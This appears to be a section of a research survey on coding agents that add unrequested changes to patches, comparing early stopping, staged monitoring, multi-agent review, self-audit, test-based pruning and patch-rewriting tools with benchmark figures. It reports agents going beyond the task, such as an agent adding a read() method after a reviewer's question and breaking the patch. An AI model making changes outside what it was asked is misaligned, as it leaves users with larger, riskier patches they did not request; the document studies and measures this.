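It is less clear how stopping to ask affects the number of tasks an agent completes. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands was the product most inclined to stop and ask, and it completed about as many tasks as Claude Code did. Asking is a bigger problem for an agent that works overnight, because one unanswered request can delay the task until morning.

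### Stopping early or working in stages

A harness could also stop the agent as soon as its own tests pass, but Goel and colleagues found that most of the unneeded code was already there by then. They examined 3,031 patches that agents had kept editing past that point, and restored the earlier version of each. The earlier versions still solved the task in 97.3% of cases, but they contained only 2% fewer code blocks (7,269 instead of 7,419).

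The researchers had also planned to test an instruction telling agents to undo any experimental edit that did not work. They postponed the test after finding that debugging steps left very little code behind. Such an instruction would do little about code that the agent writes as part of the fix.

Dividing the work into monitored stages has had mixed results. *DUPLEX* (2026), a repair system built this way, generally produced smaller successful patches than SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, but AutoCodeRover's were even smaller on most measures. The systems may have solved different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the monitoring affected patch size.

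### When a reviewer enlarges the patch

A second model can review the work before the user sees it. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a version with three roles, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A main agent writes a plan or code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic challenges the comments. The reviewer and critic continue until they agree, for up to five rounds, and the main agent makes changes only after they finish.

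One task, from the Python astronomy library Astropy, was to add a `header_rows` argument to the code that writes tables in a certain text format. Working alone, the agent solved it with a 24-line patch. In the reviewed version, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the task. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed a setting that the existing code relied on. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the tests.

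The question was sensible, and the main agent could have put it in a note to the user. Instead, the agent treated it as an order, much as agents in Lim and Neo's study treated users' questions as requests for edits.

The review process still did more good than harm. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, or 18 more tasks, although some of that difference could be chance. It also used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Review made some patches smaller. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent working alone wrote 45 lines to restore settings that another function had erased. The critic helped trace the problem to that function, and the reviewed patch took about 20 lines and passed the hidden tests, which the longer patch had failed.

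The roles may explain why the process had no safeguard against the Astropy mistake. In Qiu and Gill's prompts for programming-contest problems, the reviewer looks for bugs and edge cases, while the critic checks whether the reported bugs are real and whether the reviewer missed any. Neither has to check whether a change is part of the task. The critic's search for missed problems may even encourage additions.

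In a separate test of review comments, the researchers changed the prompts to make the reviewer support a disputed comment with evidence from the code. This improved the comments, but evidence can only show that a problem exists. The missing `read()` method could have been a real gap in the library and still been outside the issue. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope, which would address unrequested changes more directly.

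### Removing the excess from a finished patch

A clean-up method can fail by leaving unneeded blocks in the patch or by removing blocks the task needs. Researchers measure these errors with precision, the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall, the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

Suppose a patch has 20 blocks of code, 6 of them unneeded. A cautious method and an aggressive one might do this:

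| Method | Blocks removed | Unneeded blocks among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Aggressive | 9 | 4 | 4/9 = 44% | 4/6 = 67% |

The aggressive method finds twice as much excess, but it also removes five needed blocks, compared with one for the cautious method.

These invented figures are close to what Goel and colleagues found for two real methods. In a self-audit, they gave a finished patch to the model that wrote it, or in some cases to a closely related model, and asked it to justify every block and drop any it could not justify. In test-based pruning, a program undid one block at a time and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Neither method used the benchmark's hidden tests to choose what to remove, since a user wouldn't have them. The researchers graded the removals with their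 stricter check, which is based on the developer's version.

| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning | Only blocks that both methods removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,344 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% | 67.7% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% | 27.1% |
| Patches that still worked | 98.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% |

The self-audit rarely broke anything, but it left about two thirds of the unneeded code in place. The models dropped 40.5% of the blocks that changed the program's behaviour in a way the developer's patch did not, compared with 14.7% of those whose effect matched the patch. The first group contained the study's best candidates for unrequested improvements, and the models still kept most of it. If agents added such code out of carelessness, asking them to justify it should have removed more. The result fits the view that models count much of this code as part of a good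 solution, although they may also be poor at judging what a task needs.

Pruning relies on tests rather than the model's opinion. Most of its mistakes were removing blocks that did something useful that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests checked. It applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the other runs had no test command that the researchers could run separately.

The 89.1% figure makes pruning look safer than it is. The program never removed a patch's last block of code, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one, so pruning couldn't change them. All the failures were among the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which stopped working. That is a large risk for a user to take for a tidier patch. Pruning would be more useful if it listed doubtful blocks for the user to check instead of removing them.

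### Rewriting the patch

Some methods rewrite the patch instead of deleting whole blocks. Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle to do this for tangled refactoring. A language model receives the issue, the patch and a list of the patch's refactorings, and judges whether each refactoring is necessary for the issue and whether it is safe. It keeps refactorings that are both necessary and safe, marks necessary but unsafe ones for repair, and marks unnecessary ones for removal even if they are safe. The model then writes a new patch based on these decisions.

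| Model used for the clean-up | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly solved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 476 | 19.75% | 29.62% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 18.92% | 47.03% | 16 |

Averaged over the two models, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%. Six patches in each group stopped compiling. The rewrite instructions also named compiling as a goal, so some of the gain may come from ordinary repair rather than untangling. The researchers left out patches that had already solved their issue, so the results can't show how often RefUntangle would damage a working patch. The judgement of what is unnecessary also depends on the model. DeepSeek found something to remove or repair in 71% of the patches it assessed, and Gemini in 50%.

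*Refine After Generation* focused mainly on working patches. Its researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch, and asked for a more concise version. They then trained a smaller model to do the same job, using pairs of long and short patches, and called the tool RECAP. The agents needed no retraining. The researchers tried both approaches on patches from four repair systems, each of which had attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

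| Repair system | Solved originally | Solved after prompting | Solved after RECAP | Lines changed relative to the developer, before and after RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 215 | 258 | +18% → −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 303 | 357 | +691% → +25% |
| Moatless | 354 | 310 | 350 | +133% → +5% |
| OpenHands | 359 | 330 | 363 | +127% → −3% |

Prompting made the patches much smaller, but each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. RECAP made the patches smaller still, and overall it solved slightly more tasks than the original systems. It repaired 121 patches that had not worked but broke 93 that had. A user whose patch already works gains nothing from the repairs and, on these figures, has about a 7% risk of ending up with a broken patch.

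The training also had to teach the tool when to stop cutting. A version trained only to imitate short patches cut too much, and on all four systems it solved fewer tasks than the same model with no training. The researchers corrected this by also training it on pairs of patches, with the developer's concise patch marked as better than the tool's own weaker attempt.

None of these methods would reliably catch the shortened timeout line. Pruning would keep it, and a model auditing its own patch could justify it, because the new default is on the same line. A tool that rewrites patches could replace it with the requested edit, depending on how the tool measures size. The requested edit removes one line and adds one, while the agent's version removes two and adds one. A tool that counts changed lines would choose the requested edit, which changes two lines instead of three. A tool that rewards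 shorter programs might write `timeout or 30` itself, because that version makes the program one line shorter.
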